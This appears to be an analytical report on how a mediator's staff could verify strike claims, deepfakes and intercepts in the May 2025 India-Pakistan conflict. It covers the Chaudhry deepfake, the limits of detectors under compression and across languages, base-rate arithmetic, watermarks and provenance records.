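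The wrecks do not show what brought the aircraft down. Pakistan could have fired Chinese-made missiles from its fighters or from the ground, and Clary does not rule out that Indian air defences hit their own planes. India's chief of defence staff, General Anil Chauhan, acknowledged at the end of May that India had lost aircraft but gave no number. Pakistan first claimed to have shot down five, then six. By August 2026 its military was claiming eight and mocking an Indian documentary that asserted complete success, according to Pakistan Link's *India’s Quest for Narrative Dominance over 2025 Conflict Finds No Takers* (2026).

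After the scorn that followed Balakot, India released satellite images for nine of the 11 sites it said it had struck on the last night, all except the air bases at Rafiqui and Murid. Clary knew of no commercial images that confirmed damage at Rafiqui or at three radar sites, Chunian, Arifwala and Pasrur, so the evidence for the radar sites came from India alone. Nobody had produced an image of damage at Rafiqui, which Pakistan's air force specifically claimed to have defended.

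Even after a hit is confirmed, the two sides can disagree about what was inside. A Pakistani security official said the strikes on Nur Khan, an air base near Islamabad, had taken off two roofs and hit the hangar of a refuelling plane that was in the air at the time. An Indian officer said they had hit an operations command centre. Both accounts appear in BusinessWorld's *How India and Pakistan pulled back from the brink*, a Reuters reconstruction.

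To assess Pakistan's claims, Clary had to decide how much the absence of visible damage proved. The largest Pakistani drone identified from debris in India carries a warhead perhaps a tenth the size of an Indian cruise missile's, so it could have hit a radar without leaving damage visible to satellites. Pakistan's Fatah missiles carry much larger warheads, so the lack of visible damage from them suggests that most missed or that India intercepted them.

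### The rumour about Kirana Hills

India struck the air base at Sargodha, near Kirana Hills, the alleged nuclear storage site. The rumour that India had also hit the storage site combined that real strike with video of an explosion in hilly country and false reports of a radiation leak. South Asian Voices reported that Indian television channels also claimed a hit on a Pakistani nuclear base. The Indian air force denied the hit.

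If Pakistan's leaders had believed the rumour, they might have concluded that India was trying to destroy their nuclear weapons before Pakistan could use them. But they could easily check the rumour by calling the site. The greater danger was that outsiders, or Pakistani commanders with poor communications, would believe it. India's denial deserves some weight, because the air force gave up credit for a supposed strike that part of the Indian public was celebrating.

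Some versions of the rumour drew on the location of a different base, Nur Khan. It shares a military cantonment with the Strategic Plans Division, which is responsible for Pakistan's nuclear planning and has its offices over a kilometre from the air base. Clary accepts that India knew how threatening a strike on Nur Khan would look, but finds no evidence that India aimed at nuclear facilities.

### The drones Pakistan denied and the missiles it invented

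On the night of 7–8 May, drones attacked several places in northern and western India. The Indian government named fifteen. Pakistan's military spokesmen denied launching any such attack until the last night of the conflict. Videos, witnesses and later debris prove that Indian air defences fired heavily over two nights. Clary found no images of drone wreckage in India from the mornings of 8 and 9 May, so the early evidence that India was firing was clearer than the evidence of what it was firing at.

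On the morning of 8 May, India sent drones against Pakistani air defences. It described this as a reply in the same domain and of the same intensity, and said it had disabled a radar at Lahore. Pakistan admitted that one attack had wounded four soldiers and partly damaged equipment. The Pakistani public had heard that Pakistan had launched nothing, so to them India appeared to be attacking again without provocation. Pakistan's chief military spokesman said India had "lost the plot". Some members of Pakistan's elite complained in private that the government should have hit back the night before, apparently not knowing that it probably had done so.

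The denial therefore made restraint harder for Pakistan's government. A mediator urging it to let the matter rest would have been speaking to a government whose own public thought it had not yet replied to India. The denial was not the only reason Pakistanis were angry, since India had answered attacks on fairly small cities with drones over Karachi and Lahore, Pakistan's two largest.

Pakistan alleged in a broadcast at about 1.45 a.m. Pakistani time on 10 May that six Indian missiles had landed in Indian Punjab, one at Adampur and five in the city of Amritsar. Clary offers two explanations. Pakistan may have wanted a pretext for firing its own ballistic missiles, and Indian officials reported high-speed missile attacks on bases in Punjab within an hour of the broadcast. Or Pakistan may have detected and misread signs of a real Indian attack, since Indian missiles hit Nur Khan less than an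 hour later.

Either way, the allegation gave Pakistan an explanation in advance for any missile wreckage in Punjab. It was also dangerous inside India, because Amritsar is Sikhism's holiest city. According to the study described below, Pakistani TikTok accounts tried to stir up Sikh anger by claiming that India was attacking its own territory.

By morning the two governments disagreed about who had struck first that night. BusinessWorld reported that Indian officials said Pakistan had attacked at least 26 places in the early hours, while Pakistan said it had acted only after the raids on its air bases. Clary thinks neither side could have been sure whose turn it was to strike. Rubio did not have to settle that dispute. Pakistan's foreign minister recalled Rubio telling him that the Indians were ready to stop, and an Indian official said Rubio had told New Delhi the same about Pakistan.

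### False claims online

Khan, Khan and colleagues examined about 1,100 harmful public posts for *Conflict in the Age of Algorithms*, which the Digital Rights Foundation, a Pakistani organisation, published in August 2026. The posts covered May to December 2025 and came from X, Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and Bluesky, including 275 from X. The researchers labelled each post by type, such as false claims, hate speech, manipulated media or AI-generated content, and compared the number of posts over time with events in the conflict.

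Most of the posts came from Indian accounts, which falsely claimed, among other things, that Karachi's port had been destroyed and that Balochistan, a Pakistani province, had become independent. Pakistani accounts shared video-game footage as if it showed air strikes on Delhi and Gujarat, and claimed that Pakistan's attacks had killed no civilians. Activity on YouTube rose again after the ceasefire. When the study came out, every post the team had documented on X was still online.

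AI appears throughout the findings, including in many of the false pictures and videos on X, but the text gives no percentage for it. A percentage would be hard to interpret anyway. The researchers collected posts because they were harmful, so the sample cannot show how common such posts were, and they say they did not try to measure this. Much of the AI material was also mockery or fantasy that few viewers would have taken as proof of an event, such as Pakistani politicians begging for water or Modi as a muscular hero.

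The study also covers mainly English and Urdu, and could not include private messages. It names TikTok as among the worst platforms in one place and YouTube in another, without reconciling the two rankings. Its Indian data came from the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, which had published its own analysis of 1,200 posts a year earlier, so the two studies do not confirm each other independently. That group's *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War* (2025) began with narratives that fact-checkers and others had already identified, so it favours falsehoods that somebody had caught.

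That earlier work is more useful for showing how a false strike report comes to be believed. Nabiya Khan, a researcher at the center, describes a loop in which a journalist sees a popular post, a news channel broadcasts it, and users share the broadcast as confirmation. Indian outlets presented a clip from a 2023 naval drill as an attack on Karachi, a city the Indian navy later said it had prepared to strike but never did. Pakistani journalists shared footage from the video game Arma 3 as footage of their air force in action. Of 437 misleading posts on X, only 73 carried a community note, a correction that users can attach. A mediator's staff who saw the Karachi story on several channels could easily have mistaken one false report for several independent ones.

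### The order of checks

Staff can test a damage claim in five steps, ordered roughly from quickest to slowest. The delays below are mostly those faced by journalists and independent analysts. A government with its own satellites could examine a site sooner.

| Check | What it can establish | What it cannot | Delay in past crises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | That the footage shows the place named | When it happened, or who did it | Two days for the crash sites of 7 May 2025 |
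| Time | That the footage is new | That the caption is true | Nine days for the 2015 video shared as Kirana Hills |
| Weapon debris | Which weapon fell there, and often who owns it | Whether it hit what it was aimed at | Hours for the drones of 10 May; longer for earlier nights |
| Independent imagery | Damage to buildings and runways | Deaths, small hits, or what a hangar contained | Four days for the main air bases in 2025; about a month for sharp images of Balakot |
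| Admission | Losses that only the owner can confirm | Anything the owner prefers to hide | Over three weeks for India's aircraft; never for the 2016 raids |

Checking the location comes first because evidence from the wrong place needs no further examination. Identifying debris can mislead analysts if they go no further. India cited unexploded Chinese-made missiles found on its soil as proof that some had missed, which was true of those missiles but did not show whether others had hit. Imagery must be taken early and come from an independent source, because repairs can quickly hide damage. Satellite pictures taken on 11 May already showed repairs to the runway at Sargodha, which India had cratered the day before.

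Foreign officials can help settle claims sooner when they have their own information. A French official confirmed the loss of a Rafale, a French-built jet, to CNN on 7 May, the day it happened. In 2019 the United States was likewise able to answer a question about aircraft it had sold.

### When ambiguity helps

The argument for leaving such claims unsettled rests mainly on Pakistan's denial in 2016. The F-16 claim may have helped India in a similar way. Its government had publicly lost an aircraft and a pilot, but it could tell voters that it had shot down a better plane. If American officials had contradicted this on 28 February 2019, while India was reportedly threatening to fire missiles, Modi would have had less to show for the battle. Nothing suggests that they held back their count of Pakistan's F-16s for that reason, since the inspections took weeks.

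Balakot is a counter-example, because doubt about the damage did little to prevent retaliation. Pakistan knew by daylight that the bombs had done almost no harm, and it could say so, yet it retaliated the next day. India had publicly announced that its aircraft had crossed the border, so nobody doubted the attack, and Pakistan's leaders thought that ignoring it would invite more strikes.

Ambiguity made the May 2025 crisis worse. Denying an injury can ease the pressure to retaliate, but Pakistan denied its own drone attacks. That denial did not ease the pressure, and it made India's next move look like aggression. The missile allegation went further by giving Pakistanis reason to resent an Indian attack that had not happened.

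India's silence about its aircraft losses is harder to judge. Clary thinks the fighting could have ended on 7 May, after India had hit its targets and Pakistan had shown that it could inflict losses in return. Pakistan's leaders apparently did not think that was enough. An Indian admission might have satisfied them, but it might also have obliged Modi to avenge the losses.

A mediator should therefore find out privately what happened and choose carefully what to disclose. A false boast that helps a leader stop can usually stand until the crisis is over. A false report that might cause a launch, such as the one about Kirana Hills, needs a quick public correction. The drone denial was the most awkward case. Telling Pakistan's leaders the truth in private would have achieved nothing, because they already knew it. To inform the Pakistani public, Washington would have had to contradict Pakistan's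 army openly while asking it to agree to a ceasefire.

### Where fabricated footage would enter

A forger could easily remove the kind of ambiguity that existed in 2016. A convincing fake video of dead Pakistani soldiers at a border post, released that week, could have made Pakistan's denial untenable at home. If the video named the soldiers, Pakistan could have shown them alive, but a video that named nobody would have been much harder to rebut. The diplomats' tour would not have helped, because Pakistan had chosen the site.

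After Balakot, fabricated pictures of bodies and collapsed buildings would have supported India's claim for a few days, until satellite images showed the buildings standing. Forged F-16 wreckage might have been believed for longer, because counting Pakistan's F-16s took weeks. A mediator could have shortened the wait by asking India where the wreck lay and what serial numbers it bore, then asking Pakistan to present that aircraft first.

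In 2025 the most believable forgery would have been fake evidence of another Indian aircraft crash, because several crashes were real, India would not say how many, and Pakistan's count kept rising. The best way to check such a claim is to find the supposed crash site and look for scorched ground, but a mediator may have to rely on Indian police or satellite images to do this. A forged image of drone debris dated 8 May would have raised a different problem, because the attack almost certainly took place but real images of the debris were missing. If someone had exposed the image as fake, Pakistan could have used the exposure to discredit India's accurate account.

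Faked evidence of a captured pilot could be more dangerous than faked evidence of a wreck, since the capture of a real pilot in 2019 led to the threat of missile strikes. In May 2025 rumours spread that Pakistan held an Indian woman pilot, and Khan and colleagues found many AI-generated images and videos of her, most of them degrading. Officials on both sides said there was no such prisoner. An air force can quickly refute a claim like this by counting its own pilots, as long as the public and the other government believe the count.

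Forgers can also fake the admissions that investigators are waiting for, as in the deepfake reported by RNZ (2025) in which Pakistan's military spokesman appeared to concede the loss of two jets. Staff should treat an admission as real only when the government concerned repeats it through its own channels.

Casualty footage would be the hardest to check. Pakistan said India's strikes of 7 May had killed 40 civilians, including 15 children, while India said they had killed over 100 terrorists and acknowledged no civilian deaths. Clary doubts that many militants were present, because Pakistan had expected an attack and had reportedly tried to reduce the number of people at likely targets. Satellite images cannot show how many people died, and neither government is likely to let the other's investigators into its hospitals. The mediator would need names, burial records and reporting from the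 scene, which take days to gather, while a video of a dead child could reach both publics within minutes.

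## Testing a suspect recording, image or intercept

On 8 May 2025, the second day of the fighting, Indian social media users began sharing a deepfake of Pakistan's chief military spokesman, Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry. Someone had added an AI-generated voice to real footage of him at a press briefing and altered his lips to match. In the clip, he spoke a mixture of English and Urdu and appeared to regret the loss of two JF-17s, fighter jets that Pakistan builds with China. Fact-checkers in both countries examined the clip and published their methods, so their checks can be compared.

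### The Chaudhry video

The clip reached newsrooms the same day. Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, found that the television channel News18 Bangla had broadcast part of it and that the Times of India, the Statesman and the Free Press Journal had reported the admission as news. The Times of India later rewrote its story, but the web address kept the old headline's wording. The other three took theirs down. *Misinformation war rages online amid India-Pakistan tensions* (Hogan, 2025) reports that the clip entered mainstream news debates before anyone debunked it.

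The strongest evidence came from searching for the original footage. For *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake*, an article on the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, Chatterjee ran stills through a reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies of a picture, and found a Facebook broadcast of 27 December 2024. Alt News found the same briefing on the Pakistani military's YouTube channel and compared frames of the audience in the two videos, which showed the same journalists sitting in the same order and wearing the same clothes. Alam (2025), in *Fact Check*, an article for the Indian site NewsMeter, adds that Chaudhry spoke only Urdu at that briefing, about operations against Baloch militants.

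Two other fact-checks, The Express Tribune's *FACT CHECK* (2025) and The Quint's *AI-Manipulated Clip Viral as Pakistan Confirming Shooting Down of JF-17 by India*, matched the footage to a different event, a genuine briefing that Chaudhry gave on 8 May. The Express Tribune described a crowd shot that hid the join between real and fabricated material, and a jump in the sound at the same point. The December match has better support, since three checkers reported it and Alt News published the comparison. More than one version may have circulated, or the two briefings may look alike. All five checkers agreed that Chaudhry had made no such admission, but a government that wanted to defend the clip could have used their disagreement over the source footage to discredit them.

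Soch Fact Check (2025), a Pakistani site, reviewed every briefing that Chaudhry had given since the Pahalgam attack and found no such statement. It also noted that neither local channels nor state television had shown the supposed press conference. Several checkers then ran the clip through detectors.

| Detector | Reported by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Resemble Detect | Soch Fact Check | Audio fake |
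| Hiya | Chatterjee | Voice generated or modified by AI; only a 2 percent match with live human speech |
| Hive | Alt News | Audio 99 percent AI-generated; pictures 3 percent |
| Hive | Alam | Audio AI-generated; signs of manipulation in three segments of the video |
| Seven audio classifiers on Deepfake-o-Meter | Alam | Five flagged the audio with high confidence |

The Deepfakes Analysis Unit, an Indian group that helps fact-checkers, ran the last two tests. The low score for the pictures in Alt News's test was reasonable, because most of the footage was real. But anyone who had tested only the pictures would have judged the clip genuine. Hany Farid, a forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Chatterjee that his own models flagged the voice and that the mouth did not match the sound.

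Nighat Dad, who founded the Digital Rights Foundation, thought the lip movements were nearly perfect. She told Hogan that only the dialect of Urdu and some words that Indians typically mispronounce gave the clip away. Alam also heard an accent in the Urdu passages that did not match the original. Similar clues have exposed fakes made on the other side. BOOM's *A Nuclear Rivalry Enters The Deepfake Era* quotes Pamposh Raina, head of the Deepfakes Analysis Unit, as saying that some cloned voices of Indian officers used Urdu words. An accent suggests where a voice or script came from, but it does not identify the forger, and a careful forger can ask a native speaker to correct it.

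The wording was suspicious too. The speaker referred to "Operation Sindoor", India's name for its strikes on Pakistan, and described tactical shifts on a "Pahalgam axis". Pahalgam is on the Indian side of the Line of Control, and Pakistan had no front there.

None of the accounts gives the hour the video first appeared. Soch Fact Check described the evidence "as of 8 May", and The Express Tribune's article seems to have come out that day too. Chatterjee's article, which included the December footage and Farid's analysis, appeared at 1.15 p.m. Indian time on 9 May, and Alam's at 5 p.m. In a four-day conflict, the first rebuttals therefore took hours and a well-documented one took about a day.

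### A procedure for suspect clips

Staff can begin several of these steps at once, and should not wait for a detector before starting the others.

1. Get the earliest copy. Platforms compress a clip each time someone uploads it, and often strip out the hidden data that records the device and time. Staff should ask whoever supplied the clip for the original file and save every public copy immediately. BOOM found that accounts behind one series of fakes about India's military periodically deleted their posts.

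2. Trace its provenance, the record of where the file came from, who made it and what was done to it since. Staff need to know who posted it first and how that person got it. An official account is not proof. ISD, a research organisation that studies online disinformation, reported the apparent hacking of a Pakistani government account during the May 2025 fighting.

3. Look for source footage. This means searching with several stills, because a single frame may match nothing. Access can be a problem for people in the region. India had blocked Pakistani news channels and ordered X to block about 8,000 accounts, according to the Reuters Institute, and The Quint used a virtual private network, which hides a user's location, to trace the Chaudhry footage. A failed search proves little, since a forger may have used unpublished footage or generated all of it.

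4. Test the content against known facts. A public admission leaves traces that a forger cannot easily add, such as other cameras, reporters' notes and a broadcast on state television. Their absence counted heavily against the Chaudhry video. It would count for much less against a recording of a private conversation. Names need checking too. Dawn examined a clip that supposedly showed India's army chief admitting the loss of four Rafales and found that the man in the footage was the chief of defence staff.

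5. Run several detectors, on short segments as well as the whole clip. In a video of India's army chief confessing to the loss of six jets, Soch Fact Check found that one passage scored 1 out of 100 for authenticity and the rest scored 98. An average over the whole speech could have hidden the alteration. But cutting a clip up also creates more chances of error. If a detector wrongly flags 10 percent of real segments and its errors are unrelated, a genuine clip in ten segments has a 65 percent chance of setting off at least one false alarm.

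6. Have a native speaker listen, ideally someone from the same region as the supposed speaker. That person should not know who supplied the clip or what the detectors found.

7. Contact the supposed speaker, on a number the office already holds. A denial alone is weak, because a person who regrets a genuine remark would also deny it. Staff should ask for something they can check, such as the full recording of the event or where the speaker was at the time.

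8. State a confidence level and the reasons for it. On the evening of 8 May a mediator's staff could have written that the Chaudhry clip was probably fabricated, because no broadcaster had shown the briefing. By the next afternoon they could have written "almost certainly", because they could have had the source footage. Both notes should have listed the forger as unknown.

An audio engineer can add to the fifth step by comparing the clip with the original recording. Soch Fact Check did this for a suspect speech by Pakistan's army chief, General Asim Munir. The original broadcast contained sound up to 16,000 hertz, while the suspect version stopped at 9,697 hertz and lacked harmonics, the regular overtones of a natural human voice. Ordinary compression can also remove high frequencies, so the missing harmonics are better evidence.

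### What detectors measure

Developers train a detector on thousands of recordings labelled real or fake. The software learns features that separate the two groups, such as small irregularities in the sound, and then scores new files. Some video detectors transcribe the lip movements and the speech separately and compare the results. The user or the developer chooses a threshold score above which the detector raises an alarm. Researchers often report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes missed equals the share of real recordings wrongly flagged.

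A detector's score of 99 percent describes how strongly a file resembles the fakes in the training data, not the probability that the file is fake, and it applies only to the kind of file the model was built to handle. A result page from the University at Buffalo's Deepfake-o-Meter (2025) shows a score of 99.9 percent beside a note that the model covers recordings with a single face, preferably centred and facing the camera.

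Phone networks and messaging apps compress speech by discarding detail, including some that detectors use. *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (2026) compared types of acoustic feature under seven phone and internet transmission conditions. The full set of features gave unstable results on narrow-band telephone audio, but a set of four, based on the lowest resonance of the vocal tract, kept a nearly constant error rate. The paper recommends these four for explaining a finding rather than reaching it, because they are less accurate than the best detectors.

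Newer compression software can leave traces in a genuine call that also appear in AI-generated speech. This software, known as a neural codec, uses a neural network to reduce speech to a compact code and then rebuild the sound, and many AI voice generators use the same technology. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that detectors' accuracy fell sharply when test recordings went through seven such codecs. Detectors trained to treat codec traces as a sign of fakery were the worst affected. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, found that detection errors rose as the codecs used less data per second. At low rates, two of the codecs they tested mainly made real speech harder to recognise as real. A genuine call over a poor connection might therefore look fabricated.

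Language adds to the difficulty. Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues generated fake speech in 66 languages for *When Spoof Detectors Travel* (2026) and tested 11 public detectors on it. Eight caught fewer than 19 percent of the Hindi fakes, and two of those caught none. The other three caught more than 93 percent, but their equal error rates were between 33 and 41 percent on a mixed set of real and fake speech, mostly from other languages. They may have caught the Hindi fakes partly because they label a lot of speech fake, but the test included no real Hindi speech with which to check this. Seven of the 11 also caught fewer than 14 percent of the English fakes, so the weakness was not specific to Hindi. The 66 languages did not include Urdu or Punjabi.

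*Indic-CodecFake meets SATYAM* (Girish, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) covers 12 Indian languages, including Hindi, Urdu and Punjabi. Detectors trained mainly on English failed on them and frequently classified fake Hindi speech as real. AI models that can answer questions about audio also did poorly. The "fakes" were real recordings that neural codecs had taken apart and rebuilt, with the words unchanged. By that definition, a genuine conversation over an app that uses such a codec would also be fake, but a mediator needs to know whether anyone said the words.

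Other results are more encouraging. In *AT-ADD* (2026), a competition for fake-audio detectors, the five best systems averaged 81.7 percent on languages with fewer than 100 training clips and 86.8 percent on languages with at least 1,000, on a measure that penalises both missed fakes and false alarms. The winner's score varied only from 90.2 to 91.8 percent. Training on more languages therefore helps, though the best systems depend on it least. But competitions do not always cover the languages or conditions that matter here. *RADAR Challenge 2026* (2026) tested detectors on more than 100,000 recordings, some of them altered by media processing, in English, Mandarin, Japanese and Vietnamese, but none in Hindi, Urdu or Punjabi.

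### Why half the alarms can be wrong

Suppose a mediator's staff collect 200 clips during a crisis and 20 of them are fake. Their detector catches 90 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 10 percent of real clips. It flags 18 of the 20 fakes and 18 of the 180 real clips, so half of its 36 alarms are wrong.

The same detector looks far better or worse depending on the base rate, the share of fakes among the items tested.

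| Fakes among 200 clips | Fakes flagged | Real clips flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.6 | 19.6 | 16% |
| 20 | 18 | 18 | 50% |
| 100 | 90 | 10 | 90% |

Nobody knows how common fakes are in a crisis. Of the 101 fact-checks that BOOM (2025) published in May 2025, 13 involved AI, while 64.4 percent concerned old or unrelated material. These fact-checks cover only claims that BOOM chose to debunk, so AI fakes were probably a smaller share of everything in circulation. Past social media clips are also a poor guide to how often a file is forged when one government hands it over to incriminate the other.

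A second detector can reduce false alarms. If it is as accurate as the first and its mistakes are unrelated, it will on average flag 16.2 of the 18 fakes the first detector caught and 1.8 of the 18 real clips the first wrongly flagged. If staff treat a clip as fake only when both detectors flag it, nine in ten alarms will be right, but staff will miss 3.8 fakes instead of two.

Real detectors are seldom this independent. Developers train them on many of the same public collections and often build them on similar speech models, so they tend to fail on the same recordings. Suppose that nine of the 18 real clips were phone recordings so badly compressed that any detector would flag them. The second detector would flag those nine and about one of the others. That would leave the staff with 26 alarms, about 38 percent of them wrong. Most detectors failed together on the Hindi fakes that Borodin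 and colleagues tested, so a second detector would usually have made the same mistake as the first.

Five of the seven classifiers flagged Chaudhry's voice, a result that is hard to interpret for the same reason. With the accuracy assumed above, each independent flag multiplies the odds of a fake by nine and each pass divides them by nine, so five flags and two passes would turn starting odds of 1 to 9 into 81 to 1 in favour of a fake. If the seven classifiers shared most of their mistakes, the odds might be close to even. The December footage was much stronger evidence, because a genuine recording from May 2025 would hardly have an earlier version in which the same man said something else to the same audience. Phone compression does not create such a version, so this check fails for different reasons than a detector does.

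### Watermarks and signed records

Some AI companies watermark what their tools produce with a pattern of tiny changes to pixels or sound that people do not notice but the company's software can detect. If the software finds a watermark, the file almost certainly passed through that company's tool. If it finds none, the file may still be fake, because the forger may have used another tool, or compression or re-recording may have damaged the watermark. Many of the alternative tools are free. Borodin and colleagues made their entire collection with 24 open-source speech generators.

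A watermark can also make real evidence look fake. Sharpening a genuine photograph with an AI tool may add a watermark to it, and someone could do this on purpose to discredit the photograph. Staff should look for an earlier, unmarked copy before they call a watermarked file fake.

A signed provenance record documents a file from its creation. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media organisations, publishes the main standard. A camera or editing program that follows the standard records what device or software made the file and any later edits. It then computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the content, and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public certificate to confirm who signed the record and that the file has not changed since.

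The signature cannot show that a caption is true or that a scene was not staged. A camera will also sign a photograph of a screen showing a fake. Many files have no record because the device never made one or an app removed it, so a missing record is normally not evidence of forgery.

A missing signature would mean more if an institution signed everything it published. Had Pakistan's military signed all its briefings, an unsigned clip of Chaudhry would have looked suspicious within minutes. Even then, a government could leave an embarrassing recording unsigned and disown it, so staff would still need to look for other recordings of the event.

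### Testing an intercept

Most of these checks fail for an intercept. A private call has no audience, no state broadcast and usually no earlier copy online. The speakers do not sign it, and often the only recording belongs to a government that wants to prove something with it. The clip may be noisy and only a few seconds long. An ordinary telephone line carries little sound above about 3,400 hertz, so the high-frequency contrast that Soch's engineer measured in the Munir speech would disappear.

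Pakistan presented this kind of evidence a week after the Pahalgam attack. According to Dawn's *Not a shred of evidence provided by India for baseless allegations* (2025), Chaudhry played a recording in which an alleged Indian army major discussed payment with a militant named Abdul Majeed. He said that the militant was carrying two mobile phones when he was arrested on 25 April, and that any credible independent agency could examine the evidence. During the fighting, Pakistan's air force also offered a recording of Indian pilots. Aaj News' *PAF provides evidence of shooting down Indian Rafales* describes the commander of a Rafale formation getting no answer from a missing pilot.

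A mediator who wants to test such a recording should ask for four things. Agencies have reasons to withhold each of them.

| Request | What it can show | Why an agency may refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Raw signal | Cuts, changes in background noise, what came before and after; for radio, the frequency and direction | It can expose the antenna or tap, and whether the agency can break a code |
| Network records | That those two numbers were connected at that time, for that long, and roughly where the phones were | It can expose access to a phone company, perhaps in the enemy's country |
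| The device | Whether the recording or messages were on it, and when they appeared | It may hold the names of informants or details of other cases |
| Chain of custody | Who held the material at each stage and could have altered it | It names officers and may expose careless handling |

Network records are the most useful of these when a phone company outside the accuser's control holds them, because a forger would also have to alter the company's copy. The raw signal matters most for radio traffic, which leaves no billing record.

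The Pakistani recording shows why the device and its custody matter. In ThePrint's *Cyber probe picks apart Pakistan military PR’s terror claims against India*, Voyager Infosec, a cybersecurity company in New Delhi, pointed out that WhatsApp does not store voice calls, so someone must have recorded them by other means, which Pakistan had not explained. It also said that a screenshot showed the alleged handler online when Pakistani investigators already had the phone, which should have been kept off all networks. Both points raise fair questions, although investigators might have kept the phone connected to lure the handler. A custody log should show whether they did.

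The company's third argument was weaker. The company asked how a phone seized on 25 April could contain a screenshot from 19 March, but the owner could have saved the picture five weeks before his arrest. The company's objections leave the recording unexplained but don't prove that anyone fabricated it. As an Indian company, it also had as much interest in discrediting the evidence as Pakistan's army had in presenting it.

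A mediator can infer little from a refusal to share the raw material, because honest agencies and forgers both have reasons to refuse. When India published the Kargil tapes, it also revealed that it could listen to the calls of Pakistan's army chief. A recording may also have come from a partner service that has not agreed to release it.

Staff can ask for less and still learn something. The time of the call and the two phone numbers may be enough for the mediator's own intelligence services to search their records for the call. The agency that made the recording can let a visiting analyst hear all of it without handing over a copy. It can also give the mediator the hash of the raw file on the day it makes the recording. If it later hands over the file, a matching hash proves that the file has not changed since that day, but not that the recording was genuine.

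The final assessment should grade separately whether the call took place, whether the named people were speaking, and whether the translation is right. Network records can support the claim that the call took place without settling who spoke, since someone could play a cloned voice over a real line. The translation needs its own check even when nobody disputes the recording, as the competing translations of Geelani's call showed after the 2001 attack on India's parliament.

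## How far synthetic evidence could slow or mislead a mediator

Fact-checkers took about a day to document that the video of Pakistan's military spokesman was a deepfake. On the night of 9 May 2025, American officials warned India of a dramatic escalation about five and a half hours before India struck Nur Khan air base. The two armies agreed on a ceasefire twelve and a half hours after the strike.

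### The night of 9–10 May 2025

The sequence below, in Indian time, comes mainly from the Stimson Center paper.

| Indian time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 May, about 9.30 p.m. | Vance speaks to Modi |
| 10 May, about 3 a.m. | India strikes Nur Khan |
| 8 a.m. | Reuters reports that Pakistan has called a meeting of its National Command Authority |
| By 8.30 a.m. | Rubio has spoken to Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir |
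| 9.15 a.m. | Pakistan's DGMO rings his Indian counterpart, who does not answer |
| 11 a.m. | Pakistan's defence minister says there is no such meeting |
| About 11.30 a.m. | Washington announces that Rubio has spoken to India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar |
| 1.15 p.m. | The two DGMOs speak briefly |
| 3.30 p.m. | They agree on a ceasefire |
| 5.25 p.m. | Trump announces it |

On the morning of 9 May in Washington, American officials received intelligence they later called alarming. Treene reported for CNN, in *Vance called Indian prime minister to encourage ceasefire talks*, that it persuaded Vance, Rubio and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, that the United States should do more. Vance told Modi that the White House saw a high probability of dramatic escalation over the weekend. He urged India to talk to Pakistan directly and outlined a way out that Washington thought Pakistan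 would accept.

Indian leaders describe a blunter conversation. Modi told parliament that July, in a speech published on PMIndia, that Vance had tried to reach him for almost an hour while he was meeting his commanders. When Modi rang back, Vance told him that Pakistan was planning a major attack, and Modi answered that India would hit back harder. In the foreign secretary's account, published by the Consulate General of India, San Francisco, as *English Translation of Foreign Secretary's statement on the telephone conversation* (2025), Vance said Pakistan "may launch" such an attack. Jaishankar, who was in the room, said Vance had warned of a massive assault "if we did not accept certain things", according to The Tribune, an Indian newspaper.

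Each version would call for a different response. A forecast of escalation is a reason to be careful, while a conditional threat is a Pakistani ultimatum relayed by Washington. Both governments may have adjusted the story afterwards, since Modi benefits from appearing to have defied a threat and Vance from appearing to have offered a way out. But nobody disputes that Vance was the one speaking, and listeners still gave different accounts of what he meant.

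The officials would not describe the intelligence. Clary points out that it arrived before that night's heavy strikes and the news about the National Command Authority, so neither can have caused the alarm. American agencies may have seen Pakistan preparing short-range missiles, but they had often watched such missiles being used in Ukraine and the Middle East, and Clary doubts that conventional missiles alone would have changed American policy so abruptly. Another possibility is a change in the readiness of Pakistan's nuclear weapons, and he notes that Pakistan has sometimes made such moves mainly for Americans to see. Around the time of Vance's call, Pakistan's military spokesman publicly rejected de-escalation and promised India an answer "in our own timing". Pakistan did fire missiles that night, so the warning was broadly right.

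Rubio had been calling the region since 6 May with a general idea for a ceasefire. On the morning of 10 May he told each side that the other was ready to stop, and he offered Pakistan American help in starting talks. Clary thinks Rubio may have presented the ceasefire to Pakistan as an Indian proposal. That was defensible, because India had said publicly that it would stop if Pakistan did. Shishir Gupta, an Indian journalist close to the government, reported that Rubio then told Jaishankar that Pakistan was willing to stop, and that Jaishankar replied that any proposal had to come over the military line.

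That reply gave India a way to check the message, since Pakistan's DGMO would have to repeat it. This check would have caught a forged report that Pakistan wanted to stop fighting. A forged report that Pakistan had refused would have been harder to detect, because India would have had no reason to expect the call that could expose it.

The United States, which Clary describes as an "imperfect telephone" that night, still garbled part of the agreement in relaying it. The foreign secretary's terms were an end to all firing and military action on land, in the air and at sea from 5 p.m. (OPB, 2025). Rubio also announced talks "on a broad set of issues at a neutral site", which India denied having agreed to.

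Political choices took up more of these hours than doubts about evidence did. Modi's meeting delayed Vance by nearly an hour, and India left Pakistan's DGMO waiting for four hours. India officially says its DGMO was in meetings, but Clary thinks New Delhi was probably deciding what he should say.

### Losing time and getting it wrong

False evidence can delay mediation without misleading the mediator or either government. Staff may have more items than they can check. The two governments may argue about whether a recording is authentic before they will discuss what is on it. Fabricated footage may also anger voters so much that a leader who knows it is fake is afraid to stop fighting.

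A mediator can also act quickly on a false belief. It might press the wrong government over an attack, mistake a precaution for preparations to strike, or pass on a threat that nobody made. The 2008 hoax call could have led Rice to pass on such a threat, but she checked it and lost mostly time.

The remedies differ too. Extra staff would shorten a queue but do nothing about an angry public, and calling the supposed sender back exposes a false message but doesn't help identify a gunman.

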